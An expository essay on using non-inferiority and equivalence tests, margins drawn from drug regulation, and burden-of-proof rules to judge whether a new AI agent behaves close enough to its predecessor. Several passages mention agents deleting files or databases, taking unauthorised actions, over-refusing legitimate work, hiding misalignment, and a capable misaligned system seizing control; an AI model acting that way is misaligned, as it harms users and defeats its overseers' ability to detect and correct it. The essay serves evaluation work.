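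Non-inferiority and equivalence tests give different answers when an agent improves a lot. Suppose the new agent fails 35 of the 2,500 scenarios that the reference passes, and the reference fails 115 that the new agent passes. The new agent's failure rate is 3.2 points lower, with an interval from −4.0 to −2.4. It passes the non-inferiority test but fails an equivalence test at a margin of 2 points, because its improvement is larger than the margin. If the scenarios measure how often an agent deletes files without permission, it makes no sense to penalize the new agent for that improvement.

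Non-inferiority tests also suit the question of whether a cheaper system can replace an expensive one. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) compared two models that choose from a list of options and attach a probability to each. They trained Laya, which anyone can download, on growing numbers of labelled examples until its accuracy was non-inferior to that of Jev, which is available only through its vendor's interface. This took 250 to 8,000 examples, depending on the subject, except on the fact-checking dataset LIAR2, where no number they tried was enough.

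An equivalence test fits a claim that behaviour has not changed. Developers make this claim when they patch a model or compress it to run more cheaply, and customers may have built safeguards around the old behaviour. For example, a 3-point fall in an agent's refusal rate may mean it is helping with more harmful requests, and a 3-point rise may mean it is turning away more legitimate work. A developer who promises that an update has left refusals unchanged has to rule out both changes. Passing a non-inferiority test would support only the narrower claim that the rate has not moved too far in one direction.

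### Four possible verdicts

Evaluators can run the ordinary test for a difference on the same data as the equivalence test. Each test can succeed or not, which gives the four possible outcomes that Lakens describes. The table gives an example of each, with a margin of 2 percentage points. Differences and intervals are in the same unit.

| Scenarios | Only new agent fails | Only reference fails | Difference (90% interval) | Significant difference? | Equivalent? | Verdict |
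|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 90 | 75 | 0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) | No | Yes | Close enough |
| 10,000 | 360 | 300 | 0.6 (0.2 to 1.0) | Yes | Yes | Different but close enough |
| 2,500 | 110 | 60 | 2.0 (1.1 to 2.9) | Yes | Not shown | Different, and perhaps by too much |
| 100 | 4 | 3 | 1.0 (−3.4 to 5.4) | No | Not shown | Inconclusive |

The first two rows have the same failure rates, but the second has four times as many scenarios. With the extra data, the evaluators can tell that the new agent is slightly worse, and they can be more confident that the gap is below 2 points.

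In large evaluations, a difference is often statistically significant but small enough to pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) gives 12 language models the same kinds of puzzles in English and Korean. On the puzzles that match exactly, four models have a significant gap between the two languages. The largest gap is 4.8 points, and all 12 models are equivalent across the languages at the study's margin of 10 points. When an agent passes, evaluators should still report the difference, because small declines can add up over successive releases.

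The third verdict covers two situations that need different responses. In the table, the interval runs from 1.1 to 2.9, so the new agent is worse but may still be within the margin, and more testing could show whether it is. If the new agent alone had failed 125 scenarios and the reference alone 50, the interval would run from 2.1 to 3.9, entirely beyond the margin, and the evaluators would have good evidence that the new agent is unacceptably worse.

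The last row is the earlier example with 100 scenarios, where the data show neither closeness nor a difference.

Judging the result from a single interval can lead to mistakes in borderline cases, because the usual test for a difference corresponds to the 95% interval and the equivalence test to the 90% interval. *Combining difference and equivalence test results in spatial maps* explains that the 95% interval always contains the 90% interval. The 90% interval can therefore exclude zero while the 95% interval still includes it, in which case the difference is not significant.

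### Can a powerful difference test do the same job?

A developer might argue that a finding of "no significant difference" proves nothing in a small study but shows equivalence in a study large enough to detect any difference that matters. Drug researchers reasoned this way for years. They declared two products equivalent if the difference was not significant at the 5% level and the study had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the margin. Schuirmann calls this the power approach.

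One problem with this rule is that more precise data can make an agent fail. The agent in the first row of the table would pass, because the difference is not significant and the power to detect a 2-point gap is about 97%. The agent in the second row would fail, because the difference is significant, with a p-value of about 0.02. Yet the failure rates are the same in both rows, and the second row provides much stronger evidence that the gap is small. Schuirmann gives an example with a margin of 20 units and an observed difference of 10. The products count as equivalent under the power approach when the standard error is 6, but not when it is 2.

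The power approach also does not keep the risk of false assurance to 5%. Schuirmann calculated that the probability of accepting an unacceptable product can reach 6% in a trial with about 12 people and almost 10% in one with about 42. The maximum approaches 20% as trials grow. If α is raised so that the two one-sided tests have the same maximum risk, they recognise equivalent products at least as well as the power approach does.

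Many medical researchers kept using difference tests, often without checking the tests' power. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies published between 1992 and 1996 that aimed to show equivalence or concluded it. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test for superiority was not significant. Only 23% used an appropriate test with a margin fixed beforehand.

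### How many scenarios does the test need?

The number of scenarios needed depends on the margin, the power the evaluators want and how often the two agents disagree. The formula is simplest if the agents have the same true failure rate. Scores of +1 and −1 are then equally likely, so the expected score is zero and the variance is the share of scores that are not zero, called the discordance rate, $p_d$. The standard error of the average score over n scenarios is $\sqrt{p_d/n}$.

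To pass a non-inferiority test, the observed difference must be at least $z_{1-\alpha}$ standard errors below the margin, which is 1.645 when α is 5%. Chance will sometimes push the observed difference up towards the margin, so the evaluators need extra room. If β (beta) is the probability of false rejection they will accept, the extra room is $z_{1-\beta}$ standard errors, or 0.842 for 80% power. The margin has to cover both:

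$$m = (z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})\sqrt{\frac{p_d}{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2\, p_d}{m^2}.$$

An equivalence test can miss true equivalence by chance at either the upper or the lower margin, so the evaluators have to divide β between the two. They therefore use $z_{1-\beta/2}$, which is 1.282 for 80% power, instead of $z_{1-\beta}$.

With a discordance rate of 6.6% and a margin of 2 points, or 0.02, the two sizes are:

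$$n_{\text{non-inferiority}} = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 0.066}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}021,$$

$$n_{\text{equivalence}} = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 0.066}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}414.$$

Ruling out a difference in both directions therefore takes about 40% more scenarios. It is easy to use the wrong formula. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives tables of the number of questions needed to show with 80% power that a compressed model is equivalent to the original. It calculates these numbers with $z_{1-\beta}$, which gives an equivalence test only about 60% power. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, compressed models and their originals typically disagree about 14% of the time. For a margin of 2 points on MMLU, the table lists 2,164 questions, but the correct number is about 3,000.

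Singh's broader point that the discordance rate matters more than the difficulty of the questions still holds. GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, needs only about a third as many questions as MMLU because the models disagree on it about a third as often.

The formula also shows why evaluators should give both agents the same scenarios. If each agent had its own set and both failed 10% of the time, the variance would be 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 instead of 0.066, and an equivalence test would need 3,854 scenarios for each agent. Singh finds that pairing reduces the number of scenarios required by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7, depending on the benchmark. But a compressed model is nearly a copy of its original, so evaluators should expect a smaller reduction when they compare two generations of agents. If the agents' failures were unrelated, pairing would not reduce the number at all.

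Halving the margin quadruples the number of scenarios required, because the formula divides by the margin squared. At a margin of 1 point, the non-inferiority test requires 4,081 scenarios and the equivalence test 5,653. The study with 2,500 scenarios was therefore too small for a 1-point margin. Even an agent with the same failure rate as the reference would have passed only about 24% of the time, compared with about 98% at a margin of 2 points.

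Running an equivalence test is pointless if the study is too small. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses a 2-point equivalence test on 1,037 questions from the US law school entrance exam, but reports only tests for a difference on an official 77-question exam. At that size, with a discordance rate of 6.6%, the 90% interval would extend almost 5 points either side of the estimate, so the test would fail at a 2-point margin even if the two models had the same score.

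All these numbers are based on a true difference of zero, which is optimistic. If the new agent is slightly worse, by δ, then m − δ replaces m in the non-inferiority formula. With a 2-point margin and 80% power, the test needs about 2,100 scenarios if the agent is truly 0.6 points worse, 4,100 if it is 1 point worse, 16,000 at 1.5 points and 400,000 at 1.9 points. An equivalence test needs almost the same numbers, because a clearly worse agent will hardly ever fail for seeming too much better.

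An agent that is 1.9 points worse is within the margin, so it counts as approximately aligned, but few developers could run a test large enough to show it. A developer needs an agent well inside the margin to have a good chance of passing.

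## How large a departure should be tolerated?

Halving the tolerance margin quadruples the testing an agent needs, so developers have a strong reason to choose a wide one. An equivalence test can be run with any margin, and almost any agent would pass with a margin of 30 percentage points. A result therefore means little without a good argument for the margin. Drug regulators have debated how to justify these margins for decades.

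### The 80 to 125% rule

The best-known margin is for generic drugs. Volunteers take the original tablet and the generic on separate occasions, and researchers measure the total amount of the active ingredient that reaches the blood and its peak concentration. For each measure, they divide the generic's average by the original's. Regulators in the US and Europe normally require the whole 90% confidence interval for that ratio to lie between 80% and 125%.

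The range treats both directions alike, because 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.80. If the generic delivers 80% as much as the original, the original delivers 125% as much as the generic. Because the whole interval has to fit within this range, the measured ratio has to fall within a narrower one. If chance could have moved the measured ratio by a factor of 1.1 either way, for example, the ratio has to be between 88% and about 114%.

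The range rests on a medical judgement that, for most drugs, a change of about 20% in the amount absorbed makes no real difference to patients. Such a change does matter for drugs with a narrow band of safe doses. Too little tacrolimus, for example, lets the body reject a transplanted organ, and too much can damage the kidneys. European regulators generally tighten the range for such drugs to between 90% and 111%. US regulators set it according to how much absorption of the original drug varies in the same person from one dose to the next.

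A ratio is attractive as a margin for misconduct because the increase it allows scales with the reference's failure rate. A margin of 1 percentage point hardly matters if the reference fails in 20% of tasks, but it would let a failure rate of 0.1% rise to almost 1.1%, eleven times as high. A ratio margin of 1.25 would let the same rate rise only to 0.125%. But evaluators need many failures to estimate a ratio. If two equally good agents run on separate scenarios, a non-inferiority test at 1.25 needs about 250 failures from each for 80% power. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that means about 250,000 scenarios per agent.

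The 25% figure does not carry over to alignment, because nobody has shown that 25% more misconduct makes no real difference. The tighter range is still relevant, because the reason for it also applies to agents. A margin should be smaller when a small change in behaviour can do a lot of harm, so an agent that sends payments needs a tighter margin than one that drafts replies for a person to check.

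### The smallest difference that matters

Evaluators could instead ask the people affected how much worse an agent would have to be before they minded. Medical researchers similarly estimate the "minimal clinically important difference", the smallest change in an outcome that patients would consider important.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), on which comments closed in May 2026, warns trialists not to confuse that figure with the margin. The agency expects a clinically irrelevant difference to be smaller than one just large enough to be important. Patients may not consider a slightly smaller loss important, but they may still object to it if they get nothing in return.

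The agency wants trialists to justify a margin by referring to earlier trials, including those that found a difference of a given size irrelevant. It also recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, especially where evidence is sparse.

People can judge more easily how large a departure to tolerate if evaluators convert rates into numbers of incidents. Suppose a hospital's agent handles 10,000 requests a day. A margin of 1 percentage point allows up to 100 more unauthorised actions a day, and a margin of 0.1 points allows up to 10. Staff can say how many of those they would catch and how long each would take to fix. But staff may not be the people most harmed by the mistakes. If the agent sends records to the wrong address, patients are harmed, so evaluators should ask them too.

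When a trial of feasible size cannot rule out a difference that matters, trialists sometimes pick a margin that the trial can meet. In its draft, the European Medicines Agency rejects this "arbitrary achievable margin" and tells trialists to admit that they cannot show what they wanted to show. A developer who can run only 1,000 scenarios should make the same admission if testing against the margin that matters would take 10,000.

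### Keeping a share of the benefit

Regulators use a different method when a placebo would be unethical and a trial compares a new drug with an existing one instead. Such a trial cannot show directly that the new drug works at all. If the old drug prevents two deaths per hundred patients, and the new one could lead to three more deaths per hundred than the old one, the new drug might be worse than no treatment.

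The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US drug regulator's guidance on the subject, solves this in two steps:

1. Trialists estimate the whole effect of the old drug over a placebo, using past trials. To be cautious, they take the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. This is M1, the largest margin that could still show that the new drug does anything.
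2. They decide how much of that effect the new drug may lose. The result is M2, the largest loss that is clinically acceptable.

The FDA used the method to compare reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, with an older one, streptokinase. Past trials suggested that streptokinase cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower bound of 2.1, so M1 was 2.1 points. The agency decided that a new drug should keep at least half that benefit, which made M2 1.05 points. The trial ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and the FDA approved reteplase.

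M1 comes from data, but the share to keep is a judgement. The FDA argues that if it would be unethical to give patients a placebo instead of the old drug, it would usually be wrong to accept a new drug that loses most of the old drug's benefit. This justifies keeping a large share of the benefit, but not the specific choice of half. In comments on the FDA's 2010 draft, EFSPI (2025), a federation of drug-industry statisticians, called the decision "uncomfortable" and subjective, and proposed using M1 alone to show that a drug works. Drug companies including Pfizer and AstraZeneca also called M2 unclear and subjective, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet, but the FDA kept its definition.

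The European Medicines Agency accepts preserved shares for a narrower purpose, as some protection in case the old drug works less well now than it did in the past. If a past trial puts the old drug's benefit between 10 and 16 points, a margin of 4 points preserves at least 60% of it, since (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6. But the agency says that preserving a share of the benefit does not by itself make the loss clinically acceptable. When the old drug has a very large effect, even a small fraction of it may be too much for patients to lose.

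This objection is even stronger for AI agents. The closest equivalent of a placebo is the same model without its alignment training. Suppose the untrained model takes unauthorised actions in 20% of tasks and the trained reference does so in 2%. The estimated benefit of training is 18 percentage points; suppose its lower bound is 16. If a new agent has to keep half of that lower bound, the margin is 8 points, and an agent that takes unauthorised actions in almost 10% of tasks counts as close enough. The worse the untrained model behaves, the more misconduct the rule allows. Evaluators could require the agent to keep 95% instead, which gives a margin of 0.8 points, but they would need some other reason to choose 95%.

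AI evaluators have an advantage over drug researchers because they can run the untrained model in a simulation without hurting anyone. They can therefore measure the benefit of training in the same study instead of assuming that an old estimate still holds. This makes M1, the measured benefit, a useful upper limit on the margin, though it does not determine what loss is acceptable.

Misconduct is also more like a side effect than a lost benefit. The FDA says its guidance does not cover using non-inferiority trials to evaluate a drug's safety. For safety comparisons, the European Medicines Agency wants the margin set on clinical grounds, such as how large an increase in risk would be acceptable.

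One argument for allowing a capable agent a wider margin for misconduct is that it does more good. For drugs, the FDA says that a larger M2 may be justified if the new drug has been shown to have an important advantage, for example in safety. The European Medicines Agency does not let trialists widen the margin for advantages they merely expect. They have to demonstrate them, and the agency weighs them against any loss when it assesses the drug as a whole. The European approach is safer for AI because developers are usually confident before testing that a new model will be more useful.

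### A machine-learning study that keeps half

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, apply the preserved-share method to image generators. Having an outside model judge every image during training works well but is slow, so their method sends only a small share of the images to outside judges and lets the generator score the rest. They wanted to show that this is not much worse than judging every image.

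Their margin is half the difference in scores between training with the outside judge and training without one. They would use twice the standard error of the original model's score if that were larger, but it never was. One of their two generators scored 79.0 on the benchmark DPG-Bench when trained with the judge and 74.5 when trained without it, so the margin was 2.25 points. On a second benchmark, GenEval, the margin was 5.55 points. They use the observed difference, whereas the FDA would start from the lower end of the difference's confidence interval.

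A bigger problem is that the "placebo", training without an outside judge, made the generator worse, because it learned to exploit flaws in its own scoring. Comparing the judge with harmful training exaggerates the judge's benefit and widens the margin. The generator scored 76.9 on DPG-Bench before any of this training, and the pass mark is 79.0 minus 2.25, or 76.75, so a method could lose all the improvement from training and still be non-inferior on that benchmark.

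Chen and Pan's main results do not depend on the choice of margin. With one image in 32 going to the outside judges, their method scored higher than the reference on both benchmarks, and they show that it would pass under a much stricter margin. With one image in 64, it passes if the rule requires it to keep up to about 60% of the judge's effect, but fails if the rule requires two-thirds.

### Borrowing a margin from another field

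In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Resemble AI, tested the company's fake-voice detector. They wanted to show that the detector's accuracy does not depend on what people say or who they are, and set an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points.

For comparison, the paper cites three clinical trials with margins about two to six times as wide as the detector's. A trial of a drug for blood clots used 3.5 points. Another used 8 points to test whether children with pneumonia would need more antibiotics after a lower dose or a shorter course. An HIV trial used 12 points for the share of patients whose treatment suppressed the virus.

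However, percentage points of different harms are not comparable. The trialists' reasons for accepting 8 points, whatever they were, concerned children with pneumonia, the risks of another course of antibiotics and the benefits of using less of the drug. Those reasons don't apply to the harm done when a detector lets a fraudulent call through or flags a genuine caller as fake.

A margin of 2 percentage points is generous for this detector, because its overall error rate is only 1.7%. Its accuracy was 98.7% for speakers from the eastern US and 97.7% for speakers from the west. The 99% interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 1.7 points, so the groups count as equivalent under that margin. But the error rate was about 1.8 times as high for western speakers (2.3%) as for eastern speakers (1.3%), so the groups would not have counted as equivalent under a ratio margin of 1.25.

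Müller and colleagues also point out that the margin is hard to meet. When they split groups of 2,560 recordings into random halves, two of the four pairs failed the equivalence test by chance alone. A 2-point margin therefore needs a lot of data, but this difficulty does not show that a 2-point gap is harmless.

### Working back from harm

A margin is easier to defend if evaluators derive it from the harm they are trying to prevent. In the simplest case, every failure costs about the same, and the largest acceptable increase in the failure rate is

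$$m = \frac{\text{acceptable extra harm}}{\text{number of tasks} \times \text{harm per failure}}.$$

Suppose an agent handles a million tasks a year, each unauthorised action costs $200 to fix, and the company will accept up to $100,000 a year in extra costs. The margin is then 0.05 percentage points. With a margin of 5 points, like the one in the illustrative claim about coding and customer support, the extra cost could reach $10 million. A critic can challenge any of these inputs. Regulators could use the same calculation to quantify the EU code's "negligible" margin.

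Failures rarely all cost the same, and two agents may differ in ways that no list of failures covers. A more general approach measures how far apart their behaviour is overall. Let P and Q be the probabilities with which the two agents give each possible response in a particular situation. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of responses:

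$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_{A} \left| P(A) - Q(A) \right|.$$

For example, suppose both agents find a folder that looks unused. The reference asks about it 90% of the time, leaves it alone 9% of the time and deletes it 1% of the time. The new agent asks 88% of the time, leaves it alone 10% of the time and deletes it 2% of the time. The agents differ most in how often they do something other than ask (10% for the reference, 12% for the new agent), so the distance is 0.02.

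If the distance is at most ε and every response causes a loss between 0 and L, the agents' expected losses differ by at most ε times L:

$$\left| \mathbb{E}_P[\text{loss}] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{loss}] \right| \le \epsilon L.$$

You can turn one agent's probabilities into the other's by moving at most a share ε of the probability between responses. Replacing one response with another changes the loss by at most L, so the agents' expected losses differ by at most εL. If deleting the folder costs $10,000 and the other responses cost nothing, the limit is 0.02 × $10,000, or $200 per folder. The actual difference is $100, because only half of the moved probability went to deletion.

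This guarantee is reassuring only if L, the worst possible loss, is small. If ε is 0.001 and L is $1,000, the new agent costs at most $1 more per response on average. If L is $10 billion, that limit rises to $10 million.

The distance is also hard to measure. Two agents that do the same things but phrase every message differently may have a distance close to 1. Evaluators would have to group responses by action, such as asking, waiting or deleting. The limit then holds only if the responses in each group cause about the same amount of harm, whichever agent gives them.

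### Small differences over long tasks

An agent may take hundreds or thousands of steps to finish one task. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the two agents' responses are within ε of each other. Now imagine running them side by side and linking their random choices so that they act identically as often as possible. If they have matched so far, they will match again at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. The chance that they match for all T steps is therefore at least (1 − ε) multiplied by itself T times, so the distance between their whole runs is at most

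$$1-(1-\epsilon)^T.$$

The table shows how quickly this limit grows.

| Steps in the task | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

If two agents differ by one in a thousand at each step, the gap between them over 1,000 steps can reach 63%. For example, if the reference agent never deletes a database and the new agent has a 0.1% chance of doing so at each step, the new agent will delete one in about 63% of runs. If each of those runs causes a $1 million loss, the expected loss is about $632,000 per run, even though an evaluator who compared single steps would have found the agents almost identical.

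The limit is a worst case and may greatly overstate the danger, because many differences are harmless and an agent may correct an early mistake later. But a developer who wants to rely on closeness alone has to use it. Keeping the whole-run distance below 1% over 1,000 steps requires a per-step distance ε of about 0.00001 in every situation the agents could reach. Step-by-step tests on typical situations cannot establish this, because one unusual action can lead to a situation the tests didn't cover. It makes more sense to run whole tasks and set the margin on what the agent has done by the end.

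### Irreversible errors and worst cases

How much harm an error does depends largely on whether it can be undone. Drug regulators already set stricter standards when harm could be permanent. The FDA cites a 1995 US government statement that a new drug must be as effective as approved alternatives if the disease is life-threatening or can cause irreversible harm. The European Medicines Agency expects trials to show that a new drug keeps a defined amount of the existing drug's benefit when losing that benefit could cause serious or irreversible damage.

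An agent's action may be reversible in one company and irreversible in another. A deleted folder can be restored in a few minutes if there is a backup and someone notices in time, but without a backup the deletion could destroy a year's work. The margin therefore applies to the agent in a particular setting, and a company that removes a safeguard needs to work out a new margin.

Evaluators should also set separate margins for errors of different severity. Suppose the reference makes minor errors in 1.9% of tasks and irreversible ones in 0.1%, while the new agent makes minor errors in 1.4% and irreversible ones in 0.6%. Both fail in 2% of tasks, so with enough data the new agent would pass any test of the overall failure rate, even though it makes six times as many irreversible errors.

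Averages over situations can mislead in the same way. Suppose 5% of an agent's tasks involve payments, and the new agent fails 10 percentage points more often on those but no more often on the rest. Its overall failure rate rises by only half a point, so it stays within a 1-point margin despite being much worse at the tasks where mistakes do the most harm. Evaluators can prevent this by giving payments their own margin and requiring the agent to pass every test. An average is even less useful if someone can cause the bad situation on purpose. An attacker who finds a message that makes the agent misbehave will send it repeatedly, however rare it is in normal use.

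For the worst harms, the margin of tolerated departure may be so small that no feasible number of tests could confirm that an agent stays within it. Developers then need other evidence or stronger safeguards, and they should not widen the margin just to make a test passable.

### The same data under different margins

Even a careful argument usually leaves a range of defensible margins, and the verdict may depend on which one is chosen. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained language models in which a router chooses which of many small components, called experts, process each piece of text. They tested five routing designs and compared every pair on how well the models predicted text. Five of the 10 pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on their measure of prediction error, and all 10 were equivalent with a margin of 0.03.

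The main result uses a margin of 0.03. The 90% interval for the most different pair runs from −0.030 to −0.017, so it touches the edge of the margin, and the pair passes only because the edge counts as inside.

They based the margin mainly on two measurements, rather than on how much prediction errors matter to anyone. Training the same design again from a different random start changed the error by 0.013, and a standard router beat the best of the five designs by 0.033, a difference they treat as real. The margin is thus wider than the noise and just narrower than a difference they wanted to detect. When they compared three of the designs on ordinary benchmarks with a margin of 2 percentage points, only 1 of 9 comparisons showed equivalence. This is weak evidence that the designs differ, because the models were small and scored close to chance on those benchmarks. Still, equivalence on prediction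 error did not establish equivalence on the benchmarks.

The headline that all 10 pairs are equivalent doesn't show how close the result was, so Ternovtsii and Bilak were right to also publish the verdicts at 0.02 and 0.05.

### Reporting the smallest margin the data support

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, would go further and drop the single verdict. They argue that there is often no natural point at which a difference stops being negligible. In a shorter account of the work, they add that if no such point exists, neither an expert nor a convention can create one.

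One proposal is to report the smallest margin at which the test would pass. In the earlier example with 2,500 scenarios, a non-inferiority test at the 5% level would pass with any margin above about 1.4 points, so the evaluators would report 1.4 points.

The true difference will be below the reported margin in at least 95% of evaluations. This follows from considering the test at every possible margin. The reported margin can be too small only if the test passes at a margin equal to the true difference, and a valid test does that at most 5% of the time. In practice, the reported margin is the upper end of the confidence interval.

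The reported margin can help people who face different decisions. Koobs and Koning prove that if harm never falls as the difference grows, a decision-maker can calculate the harm as if the true difference were equal to the reported margin, and the actual harm will exceed that figure at most 5% of the time, whichever decision they make. A company that gives the agent 1,000 tasks a day can plan for up to 14 more failures a day than it would get from the reference, while a company with 50 tasks a day can plan for fewer than one. Each company can decide for itself whether that increase is negligible.

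The guarantee holds only if evaluators choose the 5% error rate before they see the margins for different error rates. To allow the choice to be made afterwards, Koobs and Koning use e-values, which measure the strength of evidence against a hypothesis. An e-value averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so it reaches 20 at most one time in twenty. Evaluators plot the e-value for every margin as a curve, and readers can choose any point on the curve after seeing it. Across repeated evaluations, the real chance of error divided by the stated error rate will still average no more than 1.

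The table shows the drawback of that freedom by applying a simple e-value to the example with 2,500 scenarios. It compares each margin with the possibility that the agents do not differ.

| Stated error rate | Smallest margin, error rate fixed beforehand | Smallest margin, error rate chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 5% | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 1.8 points | 2.3 points |

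Critics say that reporting a margin based on the data is not really a test. As Koobs and Koning recount, Campbell and Gustafson objected in 2021 that the agent passes at the reported margin by construction. Ng had argued in 2003 that an identical repeat of the study would pass at that margin only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the reported margin is an upper limit on the difference, which is more useful for making decisions than a pass or fail at a margin nobody can defend. They recommend that regulators stop asking for a verdict at a fixed margin unless the harm depends on one.

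The European Medicines Agency wants trialists to base their conclusions on a margin they fixed in advance. It warns that basing conclusions on the observed confidence interval instead amounts to testing smaller and smaller margins until one fails, which can raise the overall error rate if the trial also tests other outcomes.

A harder objection is that someone must still decide whether 1.4 points is acceptable. A company can adjust how many tasks it gives an agent, but a developer must either release the agent or hold it back, and so needs a cutoff. A developer who chooses the cutoff after seeing the result can always pass the agent, even though the statistical guarantee is correct. Developers can avoid this by publishing the cutoff and their reasons for it before testing. If they also report the smallest margin the data support alongside the verdict, readers who prefer a different cutoff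 can apply it themselves.

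## Who should have to prove it?

Even a cutoff published in advance does not settle what happens when the data are inconclusive. Either the developer loses by having to hold the agent back, or the people who will live with the agent bear the risk that it is worse than it looks.

Lawyers divide this problem into three questions: who must produce the evidence, who loses if it is inconclusive, and how strong it must be. The first two concern the burden of proof, and the third concerns the standard of proof. In an American criminal trial, the prosecutor must produce evidence of guilt, loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and must prove the charge beyond a reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, the person who sues has the same two burdens but only needs to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

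The party that produces the evidence about an AI agent need not be the party that loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A government institute could run every test while the law kept the agent off the market unless the results showed that it was close enough to the reference. Or the law could require the developer to run and publish hundreds of tests, but allow the release unless a regulator proved the agent dangerous. People who say that "the burden should be on developers" could mean either arrangement. The second protects the public much less, because it only requires developers to run and publish the tests.

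### How the null hypothesis decides who loses

When the data are inconclusive, evaluators continue to presume the null hypothesis, so whoever chooses that hypothesis decides which side loses in those cases. In the earlier comparison on 100 scenarios, the new agent failed 1 percentage point more often than its predecessor, with a 90% interval from 3.4 points better to 5.4 points worse. With these same data, a company that holds an agent back only if it is significantly worse would release this one, while a company that releases an agent only after ruling out a 5-point decline would hold it back.

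The null hypothesis does not determine who runs the test or how strong the evidence must be. The required strength depends partly on the allowed error rate. In the earlier example with 2,500 scenarios and a margin of 2 points, the new agent's result was 2.7 standard errors inside the margin. It would pass at the 5% level, which requires 1.645 standard errors, and at the 1% level, which requires 2.33, but fail at the 0.1% level, which requires 3.09.

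A standard of proof also has to cover things the error rate leaves out, such as whether the scenarios resemble real work and whether the graders are reliable. Even an overwhelming result is weak evidence about the agent if the scenarios are irrelevant.

### The case for burdening developers

Outside evaluators often look for signs of danger, and if they find none, people assume that the model is safe. Critics of this practice instead want developers to show that their models are safe.

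One reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they know far more about their models than anyone else. They have the training data, the unreleased versions and the records of internal use, and they usually have more staff and computing power than auditors. If outsiders had to prove that an agent was dangerous, a developer could prevent them from doing so by sharing very little information.

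But the developer who knows the most can also most easily select flattering evidence, and can still miss problems. Outside evaluators, rather than Anthropic's own tests, caught the incidents involving Claude Mythos 5. So it makes sense to share the work of producing evidence, even if the developer alone loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to give evaluators embedded in AI companies "roughly employee-like access". Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

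A second reason is that if developers may release an agent whenever its difference from its predecessor is not significant, the developer of a bad agent is better off testing less. The agent in the earlier example, which is truly 5 points worse than its predecessor, would pass about three times in four if tested on 100 scenarios, but only about one time in ten if tested on 400.

If the developer instead has to rule out a 5-point decline, the bad agent passes only about 5% of the time, whether the test has 100 scenarios or 400. An agent that is as good as its predecessor, with the same discordance rate of 9%, passes about half the time with 100 scenarios and about 95% of the time with 400, so the developer of a good agent now has a reason to test more. Developers can still benefit from poor testing, because an agent will look fine under either rule if the scenarios never tempt it to misbehave.

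A heavy burden of proof can also tempt developers not to acknowledge that a model is dangerous. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a flaw that Anthropic saw in its earlier safety policy. If the company declared that a model had crossed a danger threshold, it would have had to add very costly safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to declare it. Putting the burden on developers works badly if they also decide whether they have met it.

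The third reason is that some harms cannot be undone. If an agent leaks a hospital's records, they cannot be made private again. On the most pessimistic view, a sufficiently capable misaligned system could permanently take control away from people, which would be far worse than getting a safe system a few years later. Misalignment may also be hard to detect, especially if a model hides it, so finding no evidence of danger is not very reassuring.

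This argument is persuasive for agents that could do irreversible damage but much weaker for an agent that suggests titles for blog posts. Most agents fall in between, and for those we also have to weigh what people lose when a good agent is kept off the market.

### What happened when US drug law moved the burden

The United States has tried both defaults with medicines. In 1937, a liquid antibiotic called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 people, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. However, unless the FDA intervened within 60 days, the application took effect automatically and the manufacturer could sell the drug.

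Americans largely escaped the thalidomide disaster because one FDA reviewer kept objecting, which showed how fragile this system was. When a company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative in the United States, the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly judged the application incomplete, and each time the review period restarted. She was still asking for more data when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects.

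In 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments, which required manufacturers to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug. Previously, they could sell it if the agency did not object. They now had to show that the drug worked, with "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. This requirement also applied to drugs that had gone on sale since 1938, and the FDA withdrew hundreds whose makers could not meet it.

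The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the amendments had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market each year, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Other researchers attributed part of the fall to other causes. Critics still accuse the FDA of delaying good medicines and of approving some doubtful ones too easily.

These complaints are likely to recur with AI. People harmed by a bad approval can often tell that they were, while people whom a delayed product would have helped usually never find out. Regulators may therefore be too cautious. An agent that could catch billing fraud or spot dangerous drug combinations helps no one if it is held back while its developer gathers more data.

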